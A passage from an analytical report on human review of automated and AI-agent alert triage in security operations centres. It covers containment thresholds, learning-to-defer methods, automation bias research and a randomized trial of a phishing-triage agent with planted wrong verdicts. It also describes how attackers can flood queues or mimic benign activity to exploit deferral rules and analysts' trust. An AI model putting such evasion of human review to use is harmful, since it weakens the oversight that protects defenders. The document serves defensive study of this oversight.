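The rule treats F as a fixed sum, but the cost of a wrongful containment usually grows until somebody reverses it. If the server's $200,000 is the cost of a four-hour outage, an analyst who restores the server after 15 minutes reduces F to $12,500. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold then falls from 0.91 to 0.38. This supports supervision with veto, provided that the analyst is watching and the action is reversible. Reversal can be incomplete, because reconnecting a server doesn't recover orders that customers placed elsewhere during the outage.

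The reviewer's errors can also be correlated with the software's. The formula treats them as independent by using one value of m and one of a for all cases. A log missing from an AI agent's report, for example, may mislead both the agent and the reviewer. The reviewer is then least reliable when the software needs correcting, and her average error rate makes her look more useful than she is.

The software's errors may come in batches. A faulty update to a detection rule could make it isolate 300 laptops in one morning. At $500 each, that would be a loss of $150,000, and the true figure would probably be higher, because a department with no working laptops can't pass its work to colleagues and the help desk can't reconnect everyone at once. Unlike a threshold applied to each laptop separately, a cap on the number of machines the software may isolate guards against this.

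Finally, attackers can change p by changing their behaviour. An intruder who learns which activity pushes the score over the threshold can stay below it. One who wants to disrupt the business can imitate an attack on hundreds of laptops so that the SOC itself cuts them off. The low threshold that makes sense for laptops makes this kind of disruption easy.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) models the choice of which alerts to investigate as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender has the budget to investigate only some alerts, and the attacker chooses attacks with the defender's policy in mind. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, computes a good policy for one side against a fixed policy of the other. The policies can involve chance, which suits a defender because an attacker can plan around a fixed list of ignored alerts much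 more easily than around a random draw.

### Rare attacks and the value of p

Even against an attacker who does not adapt, the base-rate problem often keeps p low. Suppose 1,000 events include 10 attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless events. On average it raises 9.5 real alarms and 49.5 false ones, so the probability that an alert is a real attack is about 0.16.

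With the figures above, 0.16 is well over the laptop's threshold of 0.024 and well under the server's 0.45. If every alert concerned a laptop, isolating all of them would cost about $25,000 in wrongful containments, whereas waiting would cost $190,000 in damage. But the estimate of $500 per mistake doesn't include the loss of cooperation. Five out of six isolations would affect an innocent employee, and people who lose their laptops for no reason start to demand exemptions.

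More evidence raises p, the probability that an alert is real. If a second detector of the same quality examined the 59 alerts, it would confirm about nine of the real ones and 2.5 of the false ones, so p would be 0.78 for an alert flagged by both. That is high enough to meet the threshold for isolating the server when the reviewer is imperfect. The calculation holds only if the detectors make mistakes independently. Two detectors that look for the same pattern in the same log would mostly repeat each other's false alarms.

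The standard analysis is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation with a few dozen users that produced 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records were related to an attack. He then asked how low the false alarm rate had to be for an alarm to be credible.

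| Share of attacks detected | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Missing 30% of attacks barely changes how credible a detector's alarms are, but a hundredfold increase in its false alarm rate destroys their credibility. In this setting, a buyer who wants believable alarms should ask about false alarms first, although believable alarms do not help with the attacks the detector misses.

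Axelsson assumed the attack rate, and he had no data on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Drawing on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, he judged that operators would stop trusting a system long before half its alarms were false. He also repeated the old security advice that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. The equivalent for a network intruder would be to attack through activity that analysts have grown tired of checking.

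Rare attacks have the opposite effect on the absence of an alert, making it more reliable. In the example with 1,000 events, the detector leaves 941 unflagged, with an average of only 0.5 attacks among them, so 99.95% of the unflagged events are harmless. With a far worse detector that caught only half the attacks, about 99.5% of the unflagged events would still be harmless. Somebody has to test the detectors on known attacks to tell them apart.

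### More alerts than hours

Asking a person also works only if that person has time to answer. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to investigate properly, for a total of about 167 hours of work. Eight analysts who each spend seven hours a day on alerts have 56 hours, enough for 336 alerts. They would be 664 alerts behind after one day and 3,320 behind after five.

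Combining related alerts into incidents leaves fewer items to review, but large SOCs often still face hundreds of active incidents a day, according to *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026). At the supercomputing centre, the SOC's nine members would have had about 16 seconds for each alert left over after automatic blocking if they had all spent seven hours a day on these alerts.

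Delays become long well before the work exceeds the available hours. Consider one analyst with a queue of her own, who can handle six alerts an hour on average. In the simplest queueing model, where alerts arrive at random and the time each one takes varies at random, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (6 − λ) hours, where λ is the number of alerts that arrive per hour:

| Alerts per hour | Share of the analyst's time in use | Average time to a decision |
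|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours |

To bring the average below CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, she could take no more than about four alerts an hour, which leaves a third of her time unused. Analysts who share a queue do better, because an alert goes to whoever is free, but they also need some unused time to keep waits short. A manager who gives idle analysts more alerts may therefore remove the slack that makes approval before action possible.

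The cost of asking an analyst about an alert is the value of the review it displaces, because time spent on one alert is taken from another. Counting only the analyst's wage, c, makes the threshold for asking too low. Suppose an alert has probability p of being a real attack, which does damage D before a review can stop it and a further L if it is ignored. With a perfect reviewer, asking costs c + pD and ignoring the alert costs p(D + L), so asking is worthwhile whenever p exceeds c/L. If a ten-minute review costs $10 in wages and L is $1,000,000, that threshold is one in 100,000, and analysts would have to review practically every alert, which they don't have time to do.

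### Learning when to defer

Deferral means that the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. A simple system defers whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, which doesn't account for how accurate the person is. If the system is right about 80% of the time on one kind of alert and analysts are right about 70% of the time, deferring makes the outcome worse, however low the system's confidence is. If the system is right 90% of the time and analysts 99%, deferring may be worthwhile even when the system's confidence is fairly high.

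Researchers in *learning to defer* train a system to make this comparison. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who trained the predictor and the rule for deferring together. Joint training lets the predictor specialise in the cases it will decide, since improving its predictions on cases left to people has little benefit. Later researchers also developed deferral rules that could be added to an existing predictor.

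Analysts differ in skill and in how many cases they can take. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) assigns cases to several reviewers using estimates of each reviewer's errors, unequal costs for the two kinds of mistake and a limit on each reviewer's workload. The method was tested on fraud detection in six scenarios, combining two alert rates with three cost settings. Fraud detection resembles a SOC in that one model raises alerts and people review only those. The workload limit prevents the system from sending everything to the best reviewer, but it doesn't account for how long a case waits.

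Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, brought the approach to the SOC. They argued that a deferral rule fixed at training time keeps sending analysts the same kinds of alert, however often the analysts have answered. Their system, L2DHF (learning to defer with human feedback), handles an alert in four steps:

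1. A predictive model assigns the alert a priority, from critical down to normal.
2. The system compares the alert with a store of alerts that analysts have already judged. If it finds a match, it uses the analysts' priority and the alert goes no further.
3. If there is no match, a second program either accepts the model's priority or defers the alert to an analyst.
4. The analyst confirms or corrects the priority of a deferred alert. The answer goes into the store and also trains the second program to defer better.

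The researchers tested L2DHF on two public collections of labelled network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. It was 13–16% more accurate than other methods on critical alerts in UNSW-NB15 and 60–67% more accurate on those in CICIDS2017. It also deferred 37% fewer alerts on UNSW-NB15 and cut false positives by 52% on CICIDS2017. Because the accuracy gains differed so much between the two datasets, it is hard to predict what a SOC would gain on its own alerts. Ndichu and colleagues found evidence from production or the field in only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their survey.

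The store of past judgements saves analysts from answering the same question twice, but it is also a weak point. If a tired analyst marks a real attack as normal, the system applies her mistake to every matching alert and stops showing them to anyone. Jalalvand and colleagues suggest retraining the predictive model on the stored judgements and then deleting old ones, which could carry the mistake into the model. An intruder whose activity resembles an alert that analysts once dismissed could also go unnoticed. A SOC could reduce this risk by giving stored dismissals an expiry date and sending some matching alerts to a second analyst.

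### When each question delays the others

L2DHF learns which alerts deserve an analyst's attention, but whether to send an alert also depends on how many others are waiting. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) includes this queue in a model of a social media platform. The paper cites Facebook, which has about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts each. In the model, the software decides whether to keep each post online and whether to send it for review. A harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up, much as an intruder does while inside a network.

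Their rule compares the loss that a review could prevent with the length of the queue. Let r be the expected loss per period if the software relies on its own guess, ℓ the number of periods for which people will see the post, and Q the number of similar posts already waiting. With a weight β, the software sends the post for review when

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q

If the left side equals 5, the post joins the queue when five or fewer similar posts are waiting, so the same post might go to a reviewer on a quiet morning but not on a busy one.

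Lykouris and Weng tested the rule only in simulations with two kinds of post. In one simulation, review capacity dropped by more than three quarters for a fifth of the time. The rule stayed close to their benchmark for limited review capacity, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse. A SOC with few analysts at night has a similar problem. However, the simulated reviewers never made mistakes.

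A second simulation exposed a problem that matters more for alert triage. The software learned only from posts that people had reviewed. One kind of post was harmful 95% of the time, but reviewers never saw it because another kind always had the longer queue. The software therefore never learned to remove the harmful kind. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by reserving one priority place in the queue for posts chosen so that the software could learn from them.

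Alerts that software dismisses without review create the same problem. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that requests labels from analysts when the pattern of alert scores shifts. It picks alerts with high scores and those near the decision threshold. That seems a sensible use of analysts' time, but the controller would seldom pick the alerts that the software dismisses with most confidence, so a SOC would need to sample those separately.

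Saketos and colleagues applied similar ideas to language models. A model answers a question and reports a confidence level, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue of experts. Let h be the true accuracy at that confidence level and M the full cost of deferring, which includes the delay to later questions. If a wrong answer costs 1, the best policy is to defer when

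1 − h > M

M grows as the queue fills, so the system must accept less accurate answers. In the main experiments, an expert review cost 0.25, each waiting question cost 0.03 per round, and the experts had a 35% chance of completing a review in each round. With these values, M is at least 0.31, so even when no questions are waiting, the best policy never defers an answer with more than a 69% chance of being right. Once eight questions are waiting, the system can't defer at all.

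The researchers tested their learning algorithm on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, using small Qwen language models. The queue was simulated and the experts were always right. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy on the medical questions. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the agreement score as the probability of being right fell short of one that knew the true accuracies by 20 to 65 times as much as the best learning method did.

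The successful methods treated the model as unreliable at a given confidence level until experts had checked enough of its answers. A version that relied on its early estimates could stop deferring to experts too soon, so its mistake would never be found, as in the content moderation simulation.

Neither model has been tried in a SOC, and an intelligent opponent would cause problems for both. Saketos and colleagues assume that questions arrive independently of what the system does. An intruder could flood the system with suspicious but harmless traffic, wait for the queue to fill, and attack while the software is deferring less to analysts. A SOC that adopts such a rule would need to reserve some review capacity for its most important machines, however long the queue is.

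### Confidence scores and unequal costs

When an alert reaches an analyst, she often sees the software's confidence score beside it. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, even a score of 0.3 is reason to investigate.

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose showing analysts a recommendation that accounts for these costs. They first calibrate the score, so that about 30% of alerts scored 0.3 are attacks. They then recommend escalation when the score exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed attack. This threshold has the same form as F / (F + D). If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed attack costs 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09.

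The experiment compared three displays on the UNSW-NB15 dataset, using two standard classifiers. A fixed rule stood in for a human analyst under each display: escalate at 0.5 with only a label, escalate at 0.7 with a raw score, and follow the recommendation with the calibrated display.

| Classifier | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Label only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
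| Logistic regression | Raw score | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Cost-aware | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Label only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw score | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Cost-aware | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The cost-aware display easily outperforms the alternatives, but the simulated analysts are programmed to follow its recommendations. The results confirm what the formula already implies, that a threshold of 0.09 suits a cost ratio of ten to one better than 0.5 or 0.7 does. The simulation can't establish whether real analysts would follow a recommendation to escalate an alert with a 10% chance of being an attack. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 participants to test this, but have not yet run it.

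They also conclude that raw scores lead to decisions with a higher total cost, but their table only partly supports this. With the random forest, the raw score slightly reduced the total cost. Another safeguard, which escalates uncertain alerts even when they fall below the threshold, had no effect because it applies only to scores between 0.45 and 0.55, which are already above the threshold of 0.09.

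The cost-aware display also adds work. With logistic regression, it produces 7,437 more false alarms than the label alone. At ten minutes each, these would occupy the team of eight analysts for 22 working days. The weighted cost does not include the resulting delay in handling real attacks.

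## What research on other automated work predicts about human supervisors

The threshold for containment depends on the share of attacks a reviewer misses, which the calculations so far have treated as fixed. Decades of research on pilots, plant operators and air traffic controllers suggest that automation can change this share, often by increasing it. Almost none of the people studied were looking for intruders, so the findings are predictions that still need testing in a SOC.

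### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic paper on supervising automation is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. It begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

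Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. An expert who has spent months watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would have no chance to acquire.

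Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has had no such time and must act on very little information. Since the takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, the operator arguably needs more skill than normal and fewer other tasks.

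Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

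A deeper problem is that people cannot verify a computer's decisions as it makes them if it weighs more evidence than they can, and does so faster. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designer thought inadequate. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace that they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. This seriously constrains supervision with veto, which SOCs adopt largely for its speed.

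### An analyst who sees only escalated alerts

Suppose a tier-1 analyst used to judge 60 alerts in a shift, and software now dismisses 54 of them and escalates six. The 54 were dull, but she learned from them what ordinary activity looks like, such as which supplier scans the network on Tuesdays and which managers log in from airports. She needs that knowledge to see that the 02:10 login to the finance clerk's account is odd. She also knows less about what has happened that evening. When she handled every alert, she might have noticed the same foreign address failing to get into three other accounts, but now she learns of it only if the software includes it in the report.

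The effect on future staff may be larger. If people learn the work by doing tier-1 triage before they move up to tier 2, a SOC that automates triage will still have experienced analysts it trained earlier, but it will face a shortage when they leave some years later.

The comparison with a process plant has limits. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and an analyst who handles six difficult cases a shift gets far more than the operator of a plant that runs smoothly for months. Without the routine alerts, the analyst also has more time for each difficult one. The danger grows as the software improves and escalates fewer cases, because the analyst then gets less practice. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

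One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. A SOC could copy this by giving each analyst a random batch of alerts, including some the software has dismissed, and hiding the software's verdicts until the analyst has judged the alerts. Where operators could not practise on the real plant, Bainbridge recommended simulators. These can prepare people for rare events that the trainer knows about, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies for solving problems.

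### Trust that is right on average

Analysts who keep their skills must still decide when to use them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people make that decision. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, whereas reliance is behaviour. An analyst with 40 alerts waiting may accept a verdict she doesn't trust because she has no time to check it, so a high acceptance rate is poor evidence of trust.

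Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in ability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a good system and a bad one almost equally.

Suppose software gives verdicts on 100 alerts of two kinds:

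| Kind of alert | Verdicts | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported phishing emails | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Unusual logins | 20 | 12 | 8 |

An analyst who believes the software is right 88% of the time is correct about the batch as a whole. But if she applies that figure to every alert, she will trust the software too little on phishing and far too much on logins. This matters when she has time to check only 20 of the 100 verdicts. She will find 2.4 of the 12 errors on average if she picks verdicts at random, and eight if she checks the logins, assuming she recognises every error she checks.

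Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between parts of a system in this way. Temporal specificity means that trust also follows changes over time. If a software update stops half the laptops from sending logs on Thursday, the analyst should trust a "harmless" verdict less that day than she did on Wednesday. She can do that only if somebody tells her about the missing logs.

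According to Lee and See, people base trust on three kinds of information: how well the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. Trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile. This is a problem with AI agents, because analysts can see past verdicts much more easily than they can learn how the language model reached them.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse in *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation when that reliance is not warranted. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers.

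Abuse happens earlier, when designers or managers automate a task without considering how this will affect the people who work with the result. A manager who installs a detector that produces thousands of false alarms a day, and gives analysts no time to examine them, makes later disuse almost inevitable. If investigators start with the analyst who ignored the decisive alarm, they may never examine the decision to buy the detector.

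### Automation bias and complacency

Misuse can come from complacency, a failure of attention in which a person checks the automation less than the situation requires. It can also come from automation bias, a failure of judgement in which a person gives the machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence.

Suppose the software rates the login to the finance clerk's account as harmless. A complacent analyst closes the alert without opening the mail logs. A biased analyst opens them, sees a new rule that forwards invoices to an outside address, and decides there must be an innocent explanation because the software found nothing wrong. Their tickets look identical, but the complacent analyst might have caught the attack if the first screen had shown the forwarding rule, while the biased analyst might have done better if she had recorded her own view before seeing the software's.

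Researchers also distinguish errors of commission, in which somebody follows wrong advice from the automation, from errors of omission, in which somebody fails to respond because the automation raised no alarm. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define automation bias as over-reliance on automated recommendations, which fits commission better than omission. A SOC needs to consider both kinds of error, because approval before action lets an analyst catch a wrong proposal but not an alert that the software has suppressed.

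Checking a reliable system less is often sensible, so it is hard to measure when this becomes complacency. In *Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security*, Cain (2016) aimed to resolve a discrepancy in how researchers measure complacency and to test whether high trust leads to it in security work.

Gullibility is a poor explanation for why people rely too much on automation. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, described by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Training does not fully prevent over-reliance either. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from its case study of Airbus and Boeing that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots.

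### Eighteen experiments on the price of automation

If supervisors lose skill, attention and current knowledge, they should do worst when they suddenly have to work without the machine. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They divided tasks into stages, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, and counted automation as greater when it did more within a stage or covered later stages. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by people's results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed).

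| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better performance in routine work and worse performance after the automation failed. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The workload result is uncertain, since two of the 12 experiments had strongly opposite results. Rankings don't measure the size of these effects, so a manager can't use them to estimate how many more attacks analysts would miss.

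The trade-off was much steeper when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure appears to rest on only two of the experiments, both run by members of the same team, because the other four list no result for a breakdown. The researchers recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to resume the work by hand, and they doubt that a medium degree of automation is best in general.

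In the phishing case, the boundary lies between rating the email and proposing to remove it. The boundary is harder to place when software dismisses alerts, because if a "harmless" rating also closes the ticket, the rating is already a choice of action.

### The challenge from the control room

The experiments' results conflict, which concerned David Kaber, an engineer who ran several of them. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind. They would rather base design principles on observations of complex work. Their objection has some force, because the participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis.

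In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied to Kaber that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could address some of his concerns about using it in design. Jamieson and Skraaning then studied realistic control-room work and reported, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, that the trade-off did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that this did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which depends on the automation failing.

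A SOC has trained staff, many tools and colleagues to consult, so it resembles a control room more than a student experiment, and the challenge applies to it. The challenge weakens the prediction but does not show that analysts would cope. In the meta-analysis, the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task by hand, which is comparable to an outage of the triage software. An AI agent that keeps working but wrongly closes one alert in 500 fails differently, and neither side has much evidence about that kind of failure. Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously, but this agent's mistakes would be hard to notice.

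### Which effects researchers have shown in SOCs

Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) reviewed the literature on this question in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*. They screened 599 articles and kept 48, in a field that they describe as dominated by technical approaches. A companion review, *Humans and Automation*, covers 49 articles. Together they show how much of the case for worrying about analysts comes from elsewhere:

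| Predicted effect | Main evidence from other work | Evidence from security work |
|---|---|---|
| People follow wrong verdicts or overlook what the machine missed | Cockpit studies and laboratory tasks | A few experiments on trust in security tools, and analysts' own reports |
| People lose skill | General research on people and automation | Carried over |
| People do worse when the automation breaks down | The 18 experiments, none of them in a SOC | Carried over |
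| People reject useful automation | Paper mills and other workplaces | Interviews in which practitioners distrust tools with many false alarms |

Tilbury and Flowerday link automation bias and complacency to analysts' reports of missing, ignoring and not acting on critical alerts. But an analyst with 1,500 alerts a day will miss some of them however much she trusts the software, so a missed alert may only reflect overload. To establish bias, a researcher would have to show that the same analyst makes a better decision on the same evidence without seeing the software's verdict.

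There is less evidence on skill. In *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday apply general research on automation and the risk of declining cognitive skill to analysts. The inference is reasonable, but a SOC would need to test its analysts before and after a long period of using the software to find out how much skill they lose. Malamas and Koutras also write in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* that studies of trust based in security operations remain limited.

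Tilbury and Flowerday recommend more automation for well-defined processes and less severe threats, and that people manage ambiguous ones. This is close to the division of labour that Bainbridge warned about, because analysts keep the difficult cases and lose the easy ones they practised on. Their advice to train analysts is therefore especially important. They also want tools to disclose their reliability. False alarms are straightforward to count, but counting missed attacks requires somebody to find them.

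### Opponents, rare attacks and missing feedback

Unlike a worn valve, an intruder can wait until the night shift is busy, and can also manipulate the analysts' trust directly. In *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2025) suggest that an attacker might flood a SOC with alerts until ignoring them becomes rational, interrupt the logs so that analysts mistake missing data for safety, or imitate activity for which the software gives a reassuring explanation. The paper is a conceptual framework with no experiments, so it can't show how often attackers use these methods. But the methods expose a weakness in calibrated trust, because software that has been right about phishing 95% of the time may be wrong about the next email if its sender has studied the software.

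Real attacks are also rarer than most faults in experiments. A researcher has to make the automation fail within an hour or two to get any data, while an analyst may work for months before the software wrongly dismisses a serious attack. The vigilance studies suggest that the analyst would be less ready for that error than the participants were for the faults they faced.

Missing feedback may be the most important difference between cyber defence and other automated work. When a plant's controller fails, a pressure or temperature eventually moves, and the operators find out. A wrongly dismissed attack may give no such sign. Suppose software dismisses 1,000 alerts and two of them were real attacks, each with a one-in-ten chance of coming to light within the year. The chance that the analysts hear of neither is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If the software dismisses six attacks instead of two, the chance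 that they hear of none is still 53%. The analysts therefore can't reliably tell from experience which software they have, and their trust is likely to grow in either case.

Missing feedback also affects analysts' skill. If people learn only by acting and seeing the result, analysts regularly learn to recognise false alarms, because colleagues complain when their accounts are wrongly locked. But analysts learn almost nothing about recognising the attacks they dismiss, because they rarely see the result.

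A SOC can create some of the missing feedback by staging attacks on its own network and telling analysts soon afterwards which ones they and the software missed. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Staged attacks avoid that problem because they reveal errors the software already makes. However, they can include only techniques the testers know, so a good result is weak evidence that the SOC would catch an intruder using a new one.

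## Controlled experiments with security analysts

In an experiment, researchers know which alerts are real attacks, so they can count the ones people miss. They can also give similar people different tools and compare the results. Experiments are therefore the best source for the reviewer's two error rates in the containment threshold. They are scarce in security work, however, and several recruited mostly students. The most informative one, from Microsoft, used professionals.

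### A trial of phishing triage

A large company's staff may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that judges each reported email malicious or not malicious and writes a short justification. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this agent with 167 professional analysts from outside the company, assigned at random to three groups:

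| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | What they saw of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | Flagged emails first | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Flagged emails first | Verdicts, justifications and accuracy figures |

Each analyst judged 25 emails and could not answer "unsure" or go back. They could open screenshots, the source text, a list of links and cleaned attachments. The emails came from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of the 93 to be malicious.

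The agent had judged all 93 correctly, which left no mistakes to study, so Bono planted some. For a wrong clearance, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a justification written for a similar harmless email. Bono created false alarms in much the same way. Every set of 25 contained five attacks, one of which the agent seemed to have cleared, and 20 harmless emails, one of which it seemed to have flagged. The agent therefore appeared to catch 80% of attacks, close to the rate Microsoft measures internally on large samples. Bono told the Aware group that "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts 95%.

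Pay depended on speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying an attack and one point for correctly identifying a harmless email. Bono multiplied each analyst's percentile for points by their percentile for speed, and paid the top 10% $85. Analysts outside the top 30% got $35 if they had made an honest effort.

### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

Bono's headline result is that analysts with the agent would find up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group if they read only the emails it flagged and it closed the rest, as Microsoft's product does. No analyst in the trial worked this way. Bono calculated the figure from the Aware group, which judged all 25 emails.

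Bono attributes 83% of the gain to automatic closure, which leaves analysts fewer emails to read, and 17% to the verdicts and justifications. In the original pool, the agent flagged 11 of 93 emails, so an analyst who reads only the flagged emails reads about one in eight.

The gain of 6.5 also depends on the agent making no mistakes. If the agent catches 80% of attacks and 80% of its flags are correct, the gain falls to 5.0. With the same agent, it falls to 3.1 if a fifth of the emails are malicious. When 30% are malicious, the gain is between 2.0 and 2.6, because there are fewer harmless emails to skip.

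Seeing the verdicts did not clearly speed up the work itself. The Aware group took 50.5 minutes over the whole set and the control group 56.9, a difference that could easily be chance. What changed was how they spent the time. They gave each malicious email 2.8 minutes, against 1.9 in the control group, and each harmless one 1.8 minutes, against 2.4. (Bono labels these times as seconds, but they only add up to the totals as minutes.)

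Bono also reports a 77% improvement in accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious emails that get flagged). This figure also assumes a perfect agent and automatic closure. Precision must therefore be 1.00, because the agent never gives analysts a false alarm to approve. Recall is 0.88 because analysts rejected 12% of the agent's correct flags, so a SOC with a perfect agent would do better without the analysts.

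### Deference to a wrong clearance

The planted errors are the most useful part of the trial. They show how often analysts went wrong on each kind of email:

| Email | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that the agent flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Attack that the agent wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email that the agent cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless email that the agent wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |

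Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the attack emails it had wrongly cleared, nearly three times the control group's rate. Each person saw only one such email, so roughly 26 of 56 analysts missed it, compared with nine of 52 in the control group. The gap of 29 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points.

The agent's verdicts also prevented mistakes. The control group called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% in the Aware group. Over a set of 25 emails, deferring to the agent when it judged an email harmless avoided about four false alarms and added 0.3 missed attacks.

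Deferring to the agent was sensible for an analyst who wanted to be paid. Out of 100 emails the agent cleared, five are attacks. Judging by the control group's results, an unaided analyst would call about four of those five malicious, along with 33 of the 95 harmless ones. When she reads a cleared email as malicious, she is right about one time in nine. Under the trial's points system, flagging an email is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above one in five, so she should side with the agent. She should trust her own reading only where a missed attack does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm. That is surely true for some SOCs, and their analysts might defer less than these did.

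When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, the Aware group was not significantly more likely than the control group to call it malicious. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. The extra time they spent on malicious emails supports this, but the error rates support it only weakly. Each person saw only one wrongly flagged email, so the data are compatible with anything from 13 percentage points fewer wrong approvals in the Aware group to 25 more. Both groups did badly, calling about half of these harmless emails malicious.

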